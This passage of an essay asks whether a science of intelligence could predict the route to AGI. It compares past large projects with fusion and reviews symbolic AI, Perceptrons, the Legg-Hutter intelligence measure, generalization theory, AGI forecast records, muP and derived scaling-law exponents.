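|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1933 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Energy available roughly known |
| Atomic bomb, December 1942 | Several tried at once | Over four times the itemized amount | Right to within weeks | Guesses from zero to double the result |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Mostly right, with the flight plan settled in 1962 | A quarter above Webb's figure, double the engineers' | Met | As planned |
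| NIF ignition, 2009 | Laser right, capsule wrong | Laser already about three times the first estimate | Ten years late | Gain of 1.5 instead of up to 100 |
| ITER, 2010 | Not yet tested | Too low | At least 18 years late | Not yet known |

The successful projects had a way to deal with the hard part before the whole machine existed. Engineers could run an F-1 engine on a test stand ten times a week, even at the risk of destroying it. Physicists at Los Alamos could measure the properties of uranium and plutonium separately and calculate much of the rest. By contrast, NIF's researchers can learn how a capsule implodes only by imploding one, and they managed only a few dozen full attempts in the campaign that failed. Nobody can test confinement at ITER's size without building something like ITER. The quality of the basic theory doesn't explain this difference, because physicists understand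 the fusion of deuterium and tritium at least as well as they understood fission in 1942.

Money is the obvious alternative explanation. The bomb and the moon landing had very large budgets and a powerful rival to beat. In 1976 American planners drew up several schedules for fusion, with earlier dates for bigger budgets, and on the smallest budget they expected no reactor at all. Actual spending soon fell below that level. Low funding may well explain much of fusion's slow progress, but it doesn't explain NIF's missed deadline, because by 2009 the government had already paid for the laser and it worked.

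Three famous projects are also a small and biased sample. Measuring how often known science makes a route predictable would require listing every large project that began with a sound theory, including the abandoned ones, and comparing the first forecasts with the results. The N1 and the German bomb program suggest that the list would include many failures.

### Which of them AGI resembles

Developing AGI seems most like developing the F-1 engine. In both cases, developers can't derive a design's behavior from theory, so they improve it by constant testing, which works best when the results are clear. But rocket engineers can use Tsiolkovsky's equation to calculate how much propellant a rocket needs to reach a given speed, and fusion researchers can use Lawson's criterion to calculate how hot, dense and well confined a plasma must be to produce net energy, while AI developers have no similar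 way to calculate what AGI requires.

In other ways AGI looks more like fusion. Developers use a fitted formula to extrapolate from small systems to large ones, and the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often. Developers may also find that large systems differ from small ones in unexpected ways, as physicists found that plutonium made in quantity differed from their first small samples. People who think AGI still needs a fundamental idea would compare the situation to 1933, when experts were right about every method they knew but the one that later worked had not been discovered.

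Settling this would take a kind of forecast that nobody has yet made. Researchers would name an ability that small models completely lack, such as learning a job over several months without forgetting earlier lessons. They would use small experiments to calculate what system should have that ability and how much it would cost, then build the system and find that they were right. If this worked for several abilities, AGI would be like the moon landing. If each ability worked separately but the combined system kept failing in ways the separate tests had not revealed, AGI would be more like fusion. If the ability came from something nobody had put on the list, today's forecasts would prove about as unreliable as Rutherford's.

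## How earlier theories of intelligence performed as guides

Physicists could test their theory of fission on small samples of uranium before anyone built an atomic bomb. A theory of intelligence is harder to check, because developers would need to know that it holds for AGI before they had built AGI. So advocates and critics of a science of intelligence also disagree about whether developers could rely on such a theory to guide them. Advocates can argue that researchers could test the theory on brains and existing networks. Critics can reply that a theory might pass all those tests and still be wrong about machines that don't exist yet.

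People have used theories of intelligence as guides before, and later machines showed how good the guidance was.

### Intelligence as the manipulation of symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Newell and Simon set out the theory behind this confidence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They proposed that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in a computer's memory, that can stand for something. The system combines symbols into expressions, which it can create, change, copy and delete. For example, a program that stores "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", along with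 a rule for combining such sentences, can add "Socrates is mortal".

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that people can organize any large enough symbol system so that it shows general intelligence.

This implied a fairly clear route in which researchers would pick a task that requires intelligence, write a program that does it, and move on to harder tasks, looking for mechanisms that the programs share. Newell and Simon compared this to the germ theory of disease, under which doctors would pick a disease and look for the germ. They saw no sign yet of limits to the approach. They thought the pace of progress had depended mainly on modest funding and the labor of building each system, whereas McCarthy blamed missing ideas.

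They also had a theory of how symbol systems solve problems, which they called heuristic search. The system generates possible solutions and tests them, and it shows intelligence by trying the promising ones first. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking five moves ahead for each side means considering 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. A program that follows just the three most promising moves at each turn considers only 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

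By 1985 companies were selling "expert systems", programs made of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which did narrow jobs such as choosing the parts for a computer order. But no machine could do more than a small fraction of human work, so Simon's forecast was badly wrong. Neural networks, which don't rely on hand-written rules, later came closest to fulfilling it.

Whether these networks refute the theory depends on what counts as a symbol. If a symbol must stand for something identifiable, as "Socrates" does, then a network's weights don't look like symbols, and symbols don't seem to be necessary for intelligence, although someone could still find structures in trained networks that work like symbols. This narrow version of the theory led developers toward writing rules by hand. If any 0 or 1 in a computer's memory counts, every neural network on a digital computer is a symbol system,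 and the networks don't refute the theory. But *Physical symbol system*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the theory then claims only that intelligence can be digitized. That claim doesn't favor any design over another.

Heuristic search has held up better. AlphaGo and AI systems that prove theorems use it, but they rely on a neural network that has learned which moves or proof steps are promising. Newell and Simon had no comparable way for a machine to learn this.

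They also counted the lack of specific rival theories as evidence for their own. They considered two schools of psychology, behaviorism and Gestalt theory, and found them too vague to compete. They did not consider neural networks. Most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks by 1975, and many people blame a book for this.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. The Open University quotes a New York Times report that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The first full machine, the Mark 1, had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Fixed connections linked the sensors to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight outputs through weights the machine could adjust. Because it had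 only one layer of adjustable weights, people now call it a single-layer network.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, asked in *Perceptrons* (1969) what such a network could compute with the best possible weights. The usual illustration of its limits is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR, it has to satisfy four conditions:

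| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

The second and third conditions together require w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

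Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. Suppose both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total. The totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is right every time.

Researchers knew about XOR years before the book. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered harder tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points on the grid is odd or even. They proved that this requires at least one intermediate unit connected to every point. On the Mark 1's grid that means 400 connections, but its units had at most 40. They also showed that telling whether a figure is in one connected piece requires units with more connections as the grid grows.

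The proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Researchers knew that such networks could compute more, but did not know how to train them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly and failed. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending perceptrons to more layers would probably be sterile, but presented this as an intuitive judgment that someone should investigate.

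The judgment was wrong. In the 1980s researchers popularized backpropagation, a procedure for calculating how each weight in every layer of a network affects the error. Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) describes a small network that learned XOR this way in 2,232 training steps, or 558 for each of the four cases. Papert thought this was very slow for such a simple task and that people were exaggerating the power of the new methods. But developers still use backpropagation to train language models.

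### Did the book end the funding?

According to the standard account, which The Open University repeats, *Perceptrons* ended the generous funding for perceptrons. Papert partly supports this. He admits there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought perceptrons were wasting money and effort that AI could have used elsewhere. But he says their main aim was to understand what the machines could do, and that more than half of the book covers things perceptrons do surprisingly well.

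The timing counts against the standard account. Widrow's group had largely moved on by the mid-1960s, several years before the book, because it could not train networks with several layers and was successfully applying a simpler method to antennas. *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that neural network research died in the 1960s because researchers could not scale it up, and revived once backpropagation let them do so.

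The historian Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI as a whole did not decline in the 1970s. By his figures, membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's main AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. This is a good reason to doubt that money and people left AI, but neural networks could still have lost funding to symbolic AI while the field grew.

*Perceptrons*, by Minsky and Papert, probably did more to discourage people from returning to neural networks than to drive them away in the first place. It was an accurate guide to single-layer networks. A developer could learn from it, without building anything, that a small perceptron can tell triangles from squares but that only a very large one can tell whether a figure is connected. It misled people when they applied it to other kinds of network. Papert complained that AI researchers kept asking whether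 neural networks were good instead of what they were good for. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain why a given machine learns one thing quickly and another slowly, which is close to what a developer would need to plan a route to AGI.

### An exact definition of the goal

Legg and Hutter, whose informal definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, turned it into an equation in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

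Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person. In each round it receives an observation and a reward, and then chooses an action.
- μ is an environment, which determines the observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
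- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent that expects 10 to do well on average.

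Suppose only two environments exist. Each has two buttons, up and down, and offers rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in successive rounds. Environment A gives the reward whenever the agent presses up. Environment B gives it for the first press, and after that whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. If the shortest description of A takes 3 bits and that of B takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

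An agent that always presses up gets a total reward of 1 in A but only the first reward, 1/2, in B. Its universal intelligence is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2 = 0.141. An agent that learns can do better. It presses up twice, and if the second press gives no reward, it infers that it is in B and starts to alternate.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
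| Alternates, starting with up | 0.67 | 1 | 0.115 |
| Presses up twice, then does whatever pays | 1 | 0.75 | 0.148 |

No agent can score higher than the learner in this example, because the learner bets on the simpler environment until it has evidence against that environment.

The ranking depends on the programming language. In a language where B takes 3 bits to describe and A takes 5, the alternating agent scores 0.146 and the learner 0.125. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem and expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to define it.

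Nobody can calculate the score for the full set of environments. Finding an environment's complexity requires finding the shortest program that describes it. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all, so there may always be a shorter program still running that could give the right description. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that the exact score is computable only in the limit, as computing time grows without end.

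Legg and Hutter also describe a perfect agent, AIXI, which considers every possible environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary text. A computer that ran a billion billion of them a second would need about 80,000 years to run them all once, even if none ran forever. Legg and Hutter call such calculations infeasible and say they are offering a definition, not a test.

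Newell and Simon had noted that knowing how to test for a solution doesn't mean knowing how to produce one. Legg and Hutter's equation likewise defines what a perfect agent would achieve, but not how to build even a fairly good one with realistic resources. They deliberately left out efficiency because, they argued, people do not normally judge how intelligent something is by the resources it uses. That is reasonable for a definition, but predicting the route to AGI is mostly a question about resources.

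A more modest test from the same paper has held up better. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses text, which is equivalent to how well it predicts text. The best programs then needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 per token is about 0.7 bits per character if a token averages four characters, though on different text. So the test identified a quantity that developers later improved a great deal, but it didn't show that very large networks were the way to improve it.

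### Why large networks were supposed to fail

Classical learning theory also favors simplicity, but in this case mathematicians have proved why it helps. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with someone who wants to predict from a mango's color and softness whether it will taste good. The person tastes some mangoes and looks for a rule that fits them. The rule's error may be larger on new mangoes than on those already tasted, and the difference is called the generalization gap.

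With enough candidate rules, one of them will fit the tasted mangoes by luck. The theory therefore limits the gap according to how many different patterns the whole set of rules could fit. A simple version, for a finite set of rules, is:

gap ≤ √[(ln H + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ (2m)]

H is the number of rules, m is the number of examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The limit assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. With 1,000 rules, 50,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the gap is at most about 0.01, or one percentage point.

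For a neural network, the formula gives no useful limit. A network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of about 53 million possible settings, so ln H is about 37 million. With the same 50,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, but the gap can't exceed 100 percentage points anyway.

Many researchers concluded that a network with far more weights than examples would memorize its training data and do badly on anything new. They recommended smaller models or regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions during training. They treated a perfect score on the training data as a warning sign.

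Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained a network of that size, with about 33 weights for every training picture. It correctly classified all the training pictures and 89% of new ones. Then they gave each training picture a random label, so that a cat might be labelled a truck, and trained the same network again.

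| Network | Weights | Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, with regularization | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 89% |
| Inception, without regularization | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 86% |
| Inception, without regularization | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 10% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, without regularization | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52% |

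The random labels gave the network no pattern to learn, but it still memorized all 50,000 of them, and training took only slightly longer than before. It did no better than guessing on new pictures. The network could even memorize labels for pictures made of random noise. On a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a similar network fitted 95% of the random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted its settings for the task.

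The experiment used the same network, at the same size and with the same training procedure, on true labels and random ones, but only the network trained on true labels generalized well. Any explanation of the good result must therefore also take account of the data. Regularization can't be the main reason, since turning it off lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. Nor can the number of weights, because the plain network had slightly more than Inception and did far worse.

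Mikhail Belkin and colleagues later found that as a network grows, its error on new data can fall, then rise as the classical theory suggests, and then fall again once the network is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Anyone who stopped enlarging the network when the error began to rise would have missed the second fall.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, none of this contradicts the theorems, which guarantee a small gap if the set of possible rules is simple enough and don't cover other cases. Researchers had taken the lack of a guarantee to mean probable failure, much as readers of *Perceptrons* had taken a proof about one layer to apply to all neural networks. The theory also never measured complexity just by counting weights. A family of sine waves with a single adjustable number is infinitely complex by the theory's standard, because it can fit an unlimited variety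 of patterns.

Many researchers now suspect that the training procedure favors simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation relies on the simplicity of a single rule, whereas mathematicians have connected good generalization only to the simplicity of a set of rules. How simple a single rule looks also depends on the language used to describe it, the same difficulty Legg and Hutter ran into.

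Classical theory probably did some harm as a guide to AGI. LeCun blamed the long neglect of neural networks on the demand for proofs, and the theory gave people a respectable reason to distrust large networks in particular. But few developers used its formulas directly to design systems, so it's hard to say how much the theory delayed them.

### Ninety-five predictions

Forecasts of AGI offer a broader check than these four theories. If experts had understood intelligence well enough to predict the route to AGI, their predicted dates for it should have begun to agree. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 on and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a prediction gave a range.

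Experts' predicted dates for AI were commonly fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and most of those were for similar waits. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

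Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor record of AI predictions partly to a lack of feedback. People become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets almost no feedback until then. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress that needs "grind", meaning hard work and money, and progress that needs "insight". People forecast grind fairly well but not insight, and Armstrong and Sotala think many forecasters assumed that AI needed only grind without showing that it did.

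Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates for AI, came from misreading a column in their spreadsheet (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). The column recorded how a person had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had ended up in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI may be optimists to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that knowing more about AGI makes people expect it sooner.

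Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the main conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely and many of their predictions had failed. That seems right, though the data have other weaknesses. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an estimate that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI had been made by 2018, so the 95 are a small and possibly unusual sample. A prediction of "about twenty years away" can also be right. Someone who made it in 2010 was predicting 2030, when forecasters on Metaculus now expect AGI.

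The misread column roughly separated people who relied on authority or intuition from people who gave a model or an argument, so it accidentally comes close to testing whether a theory helps. The two groups chose similar dates, and the data contain no sign that people who reasoned from a model agreed with one another more than the rest did. Grace warns, however, that the groups were too jumbled to support a firm conclusion.

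### What would make a theory trustworthy

To guide developers, a theory would have to apply to machines they can afford to build, and let them tell when they have gone beyond its limits. It would have to use quantities they can measure before they build the full system. Most of all, it would have to let them predict from a design and a task that a certain network, with certain training, will learn a certain skill at roughly a certain cost. Minsky and Papert came closest to this, for a very simple kind of network called the perceptron. Papert recalls that although they both knew perceptrons extremely well, it sometimes took them years to find out whether one of their intuitions was true.

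Advocates of a science of intelligence can reply that these theories failed because the science was young. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists wrongly believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. About a century after Antoine Lavoisier replaced that theory, Mendeleev predicted the properties of unknown elements. Researchers today can also examine the internal parts of large trained networks, which researchers in 1975 did not have, and repeat an experiment on the same network thousands of times. And these four theories are not a fair sample, because people remember them partly for failing in interesting ways.

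This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a theory of intelligence is impossible, but it is less help to a developer deciding whether to trust a particular theory now. Newell and Simon did not think their science was too young to guide anyone, and they had twenty years of working programs as evidence. A developer with a new theory in 2026 could be in the same position.

A record of predictions would help to settle whether a theory of intelligence can guide developers. Researchers would publish what their theory predicts about a range of new systems before anyone trains them, including some very unlike those used to develop the theory. They would then compare the theory's errors with those of experienced developers' guesses and forecasters' trend extrapolations. If the theory did better, and its errors stayed small even for the least familiar designs, developers would have good reason to trust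 it somewhat beyond existing machines. If its errors grew as designs became less familiar, developers should not use it to plan a route to AGI.

Critics could look for a result like Zhang and colleagues' by finding two systems that are identical in everything the theory measures but have very different abilities. A single clear case would prove that the theory leaves out something important, as the random labels did for every explanation based on the network alone.

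## What the science of deep learning can predict now

Advocates and critics of a science of intelligence also disagree about whether a theory that makes good predictions is already emerging. Even if one is, it might not predict anything a developer needs to know to plan a route to AGI.

### The case for a learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is on its way. They admit that developers still find most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they see the beginnings of a mathematical account of how networks change during training, which they call learning mechanics, after classical, statistical and quantum mechanics. Like statistical mechanics, which explains the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, it would mostly describe averages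 and totals, not individual weights.

Some researchers are hopeful about a science of deep learning partly because networks are easy to study. Researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights, and they can record every weight at every step, which nobody can do with a brain. The science is still difficult because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a good mathematical description of the data.

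The paper gives five kinds of evidence. One is that researchers can exactly solve the equations describing some simplified networks. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues did this for networks that only multiply and add, without the nonlinear steps that let ordinary networks represent complicated patterns. They found that these networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

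Networks also become simpler to analyze if theorists imagine them as infinitely wide, with infinitely many units in each layer. Such a network can learn by developing internal features that suit the data, or its features can stay almost fixed while tiny changes in the weights add up to the right output. Which happens depends on how strongly the developer scales down the network's output, as it does in real networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 units with its output multiplied by either 0.1 or 30. The weights grew and lined up with the relevant patterns when the multiplier was 0.1, but barely moved when it was 30, even though the loss fell.

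Some quantities follow simple laws that researchers found by experiment. Scaling laws are the best known, but there is also a law for sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the network's current position. Suppose a ball is at distance x from the bottom of a valley with sharpness s. A training step of size η moves it to (1 − ηs) × x. If ηs is 1.5, the ball lands on the other side at half the distance, but if ηs is 2.5, it lands one and a half times as far away and gets farther with each step. The ball moves away from the bottom whenever the sharpness is above 2 ÷ η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the data at once, the sharpness rose to about this value and stayed there. With a step size of 0.01, it would level off near 200. Theorists have since explained fairly well why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises.

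Different networks often learn much the same thing. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This suggests that a theory of one design might apply to others, although researchers don't agree on how to measure similarity between networks.

The remaining evidence concerns the settings a developer chooses before training, and it has had the clearest practical use.

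### Carrying settings from a small network to a large one

Developers can try many step sizes on a small network, but doing that on a very large one takes too much computation, and the best value there may be different. In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang and colleagues widened a simple network from 256 units per layer to 8,192, and the best step size changed by about a factor of ten. The small network's best value gave very bad results on the large one.

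A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the last layer receives a signal of +1 or −1 from each unit, multiplies each signal by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights start out random, so most of these products cancel. But a training step moves every weight in the direction that improves the output, so the changes all add up. If each weight moves by 0.001, the output changes by about 0.26 in a network with 256 units and by about 8.2 in one with 8,192. The second network is 32 times wider, so the developer has to divide its step size by 32 to get the same change.

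Other layers need different corrections. The full set of rules is called the maximal update parametrization, or muP. It aims to let every layer learn as much as possible at any width without the signals growing out of control. For Adam, a training procedure that developers commonly use for language models, the rules for a network 32 times wider are:

| Weights | Step size | Typical starting size of the weights |
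|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | Divide by 32 | Divide by √32, or about 5.7 |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | Divide by 32 | Divide by 32 |

Researchers usually left all the step sizes unchanged and divided the starting size of the output weights by only 5.7. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also need a small change to how they compare words.

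*Tensor Programs V* (2022) used muP to choose settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights by experimenting on a model with 40 million. The resulting large model beat the published scores for GPT-3 of that size, and the experiments took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls muP a notable achievement of deep learning theory, which seems fair. It came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, and developers can use it to choose good training settings for a model they haven't built. But Simon and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't fully explain why muP works so well at ordinary widths.

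The original theory also covered only width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best settings still change if a developer trains for longer or processes more text at each step, and gave rules for adjusting them in both cases. For example, a developer who processes four times as much text per step should double the step size. The researchers, most of them at Apple, then tuned a model with 50 million weights, choosing separate settings for each kind of component. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. When they used the separate settings in a run with about 600 times as much computation, the advantage shrank to 1.32 times. That run used about one two-thousandth of the computation used to train DeepMind's Chinchilla.

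### Deriving the value of more text

muP helps developers choose settings, but it doesn't tell them how much a larger run will improve the model. Simon and colleagues think a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws is whether it can predict their exponents, the numbers that set how quickly the loss falls.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent for the amount of training text. Ganguli, who proposed the four-part programme for a science of intelligence, is one of them. Their theory uses two measurements of the text:

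- Words that are close together are more strongly related than words that are far apart. In TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, the strength of the relation falls in proportion to distance^(−0.88).
- The next word is easier to guess for someone who has seen more of the preceding words. In TinyStories, the remaining uncertainty falls in proportion to (number of words seen)^(−0.325).

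A model can learn from a distant word only if it has enough text to tell a real relation from coincidence. The random error in such a measurement shrinks with the square root of the amount of text. So with ten times as much text, the model can use words about 10^(1 ÷ (2 × 0.88)), or 3.7, times as far back. Seeing 3.7 times as many words cuts the remaining uncertainty by about 35%. In general:

data exponent = uncertainty exponent ÷ (2 × correlation exponent)

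For TinyStories this gives 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88) = 0.185. The researchers trained models on different amounts of text and compared the results with the prediction, then did the same with a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
| Observed, first five points on the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
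| Observed, first eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, first twelve points | 0.149 to 0.175 | No data |

The curves agree well, especially since the researchers didn't adjust anything to make them match. The observed exponent for TinyStories drifts down as they include more points, though. They expected the prediction to fail eventually because each model can take in only a limited stretch of text.

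The prediction required trained language models as well as the text. Nobody can count every possible sequence of words, so Cagnetta and colleagues used the models to estimate the uncertainty exponent. Different designs gave similar values, which suggests that the exponent reflects the text and not the model. But a developer couldn't get the exponent this way before training any models.

Small errors in an exponent also change the forecast a lot. For WikiText, the predicted range implies that halving the reducible part of the loss would take between 65 and 394 times as much text. The theory gives only the rate of improvement, not the starting level, which may differ a lot between designs. The models had at most about a billion weights and used only a few tens of words of context, whereas the largest commercial models train on trillions of words and can take in whole books.

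### Two proposed principles

Poggio and Gabrieli are looking for something more general than a theory of training. The first of their two principles, sparse compositionality, is that useful calculations consist of many small steps, each depending on only a few inputs. To multiply eight numbers, for example, a person can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on.

The number of adjustable numbers needed to approximate a function can grow exponentially with its number of inputs, a problem mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. By Poggio's figures, approximating an arbitrary smooth function of 1,000 inputs to within 0.1 could take about 10^1000 adjustable numbers. If the function consists of small steps and a deep network has a structure that matches them, it needs closer to 100,000.

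Mathematicians have proved much of this. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) shows that anything a computer can calculate efficiently has this structure. The proof unrolls the program into a circuit whose parts each have at most three inputs, then replaces each part with a tiny neural network.

But a network that can represent a calculation can't necessarily learn it, as Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, stress in *Position* (2025). For example, a computer can encrypt a message quickly, so some network of reasonable size could too. But if networks could learn every such calculation from examples, they could break any cipher. Learning becomes much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps, which may partly explain why language models do better when they write out their reasoning.

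The theorem is also too broad to help a developer choose a design. It covers everything a computer can do efficiently, from payroll to chess, much as the broad version of Newell and Simon's theory covered every program on a digital computer.

The other principle, genericity, is that real tasks contain simple signals that point training in the right direction. It is meant to explain why training finds good solutions, and Poggio and Gabrieli call it more conjectural. Suppose 101 people vote yes or no, and a network has to learn which side won. Each person's vote matches the result about 54% of the time, which is a small clue. If the network instead has to learn whether the number of yes votes is odd, a single vote gives no clue. If genericity is right, most tasks people care about are like the first. This is plausible, given how well training works, but nobody has proved it or found a way to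 check in advance whether it holds for a new task.

In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) makes the testable prediction that developers should be able to delete most of the weights in certain layers of a transformer with little loss of accuracy. Poggio also says that nobody knows whether everything a brain does is efficiently computable, and suggests that emotions and drives may not be. If they are not, brains and machines might not fully share the principle of sparse compositionality, and the argument for a map requires that they do.

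### Is any of this useful?

*Quick Paper Review*, posted in April 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be useful or broad. The reviewer thinks theorists have mostly explained things that people had already found by experiment. muP is the main exception, but the reviewer says people could have found similar rules by experiment or with a simple model, and that engineers report little use for the theory in work on large language models.

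The calculation with 256 and 8,192 units supports part of this, since it gives one of muP's rules in a few lines. But such a shortcut is easier to find once someone has the answer, and it doesn't show that the rules for all the layers fit together. The Apple results also suggest that the theory can save money, though they don't show how many companies use it for their largest models.

Simon and colleagues list other uses, including scaling laws and new training procedures that theory helped to inspire. Scaling laws are weak support because researchers found them by experiment. The training procedures are better support, but the same paper lists as an unsolved problem why some procedures work better than others.

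They also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that large networks are recent and that experiments on them are quick. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as muP was.

### A theory of data instead

A commenter on the review argued that if good mathematics about networks has so little practical use for the best language models, the important complexity is probably in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to calculate how similar two skills are. A developer who could do so might be able to predict which skills a model would learn from which training material.

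The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a theory must take account of the data, so later theory deserves no credit for showing it. The reviewer also doubted that a theory of data would be more useful, since what a system learns depends on the learner as well as the data.

Simon and colleagues think researchers need both theories, and the work on exponents supports that view. The exponent is predicted entirely from statistics of the text, but the prediction holds only for networks that quickly learn to use the words within their reach. The researchers who made the prediction expect shallow networks to do much worse on the same text.

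### If AI finds the theory first

Another objection is that people needn't work on a theory of deep learning because AI will work one out first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems.

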